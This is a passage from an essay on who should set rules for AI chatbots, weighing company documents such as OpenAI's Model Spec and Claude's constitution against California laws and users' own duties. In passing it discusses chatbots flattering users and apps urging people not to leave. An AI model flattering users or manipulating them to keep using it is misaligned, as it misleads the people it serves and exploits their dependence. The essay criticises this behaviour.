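Adults also may not have chosen to become dependent. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that dependence can grow out of routine use, because each pleasantly surprising exchange makes people more inclined to turn to AI and less to other people. Companies' business models then reinforce the shift. This is a good reason to give people chances to reconsider their use, but not to overrule what they then decide. A sensible compromise would let the woman set her own limit in the afternoon, when she is thinking clearly, and forbid the app from urging her to drop it at midnight.

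Paternalism towards children is widely accepted, but it can go too far. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a separate California law on social media because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Adam's Law is easier to defend on this point, since it limits children's access to chatbots without ending it. A boy could still tell a chatbot that he is gay before he tells his parents.

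### Whether companies should write the rules

Even good rules can be troubling if the company that profits from a chatbot writes them alone, and that company can also change them. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort in 2024. OpenAI announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. Most users had no say in that decision, and they have no say in what counts as healthy reliance under Claude's constitution.

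OpenAI replies that it publishes its rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and argues that a public document gives people something concrete to question and improve. This is a real benefit, although OpenAI remains free to ignore the criticism it receives. Mowshowitz could compare the new Spec with the old one line by line, which he could not have done if the rules existed only in a training process.

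*Living constitutions* proposes letting the public help write such documents. This would give the rules a better claim to represent the people who live with them, though it leaves open which people those would be. A majority might want chatbots to tell children that homosexuality is wrong, or might vote for more flattery. Public participation seems most useful on questions where reasonable people differ and the company has no special knowledge, such as how long a chatbot should keep answering a man who asks for permission to shower.

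Companies would still influence the rules if legislatures wrote all of them. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law may mean that the law is good, or that OpenAI can comply with it more easily than its smaller rivals can. Outsiders could judge the law more easily by its effects than by OpenAI's support. The law requires large companies to pay for independent audits by 2029, but the public will see only a summary.

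Legislatures are best at setting a few firm limits that a company would be tempted to relax, such as a ban on manipulating people who try to leave. Developers are better placed to write guidance on tone and judgment, because they can test it and correct it within weeks. SB 243's rules for minors will have lasted exactly one year. The legislature replaced them without any evidence from a trial about whether the required reminders had worked.

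### Which duties users can carry out

The relational norms that Earp and colleagues describe suggest that designers should make a chatbot's limits clear before someone confides in it. A general assistant could also tell the user when a conversation has moved from advice into something more like therapy, where people expect confidentiality that the assistant may not offer.

Users should ask whether a chatbot can do what its role requires. They should also avoid bringing unrealistic expectations from chatbots into their human relationships, a risk Earp and colleagues warn about. For example, a woman used to a chatbot that never tires of listening should not resent her husband for falling asleep while she talks.

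It makes sense to assign a duty only to someone who can carry it out. Users can do some things that nobody else can, because they have the information. Only the woman knows that she cancelled on her sister three times, or that a friend's message was meant for her alone. When she asks for advice, she can mention the cancellations and leave out the friend's message. She can also decide whether to read a message before sending it, and no law could usefully make that decision for her.

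She has much less control over flattery, which people mostly fail to resist even with a warning on the screen. She can test a verdict by telling the story from her sister's side, but she can't be expected to do that every time. So the main duty to make flattery rarer falls on developers, who can measure it across millions of conversations.

Laws are needed where a company could prevent a harm but profits from allowing it, as with hidden commissions or messages pleading with users to stay in an app. They are also needed to protect people who never agreed to anything, such as bystanders filmed with smart glasses, since not every user will ask before recording.

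These duties also depend on the person's condition. The man who asks for permission each morning may be the last to notice that it has become a habit. The chatbot could detect the pattern first if it stores their past conversations, and his brother might notice if they still talk. It would be unfair to blame him for not setting a limit when his anxiety prevents it, but also wrong to make every decision for him.

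California's new law gives parents some means to carry out their duties on behalf of their children. From July 2027, if the family lives there, the woman will be able to link her account to her son's and change his two-hour limit. She will have to decide whether his history homework should count towards the limit.
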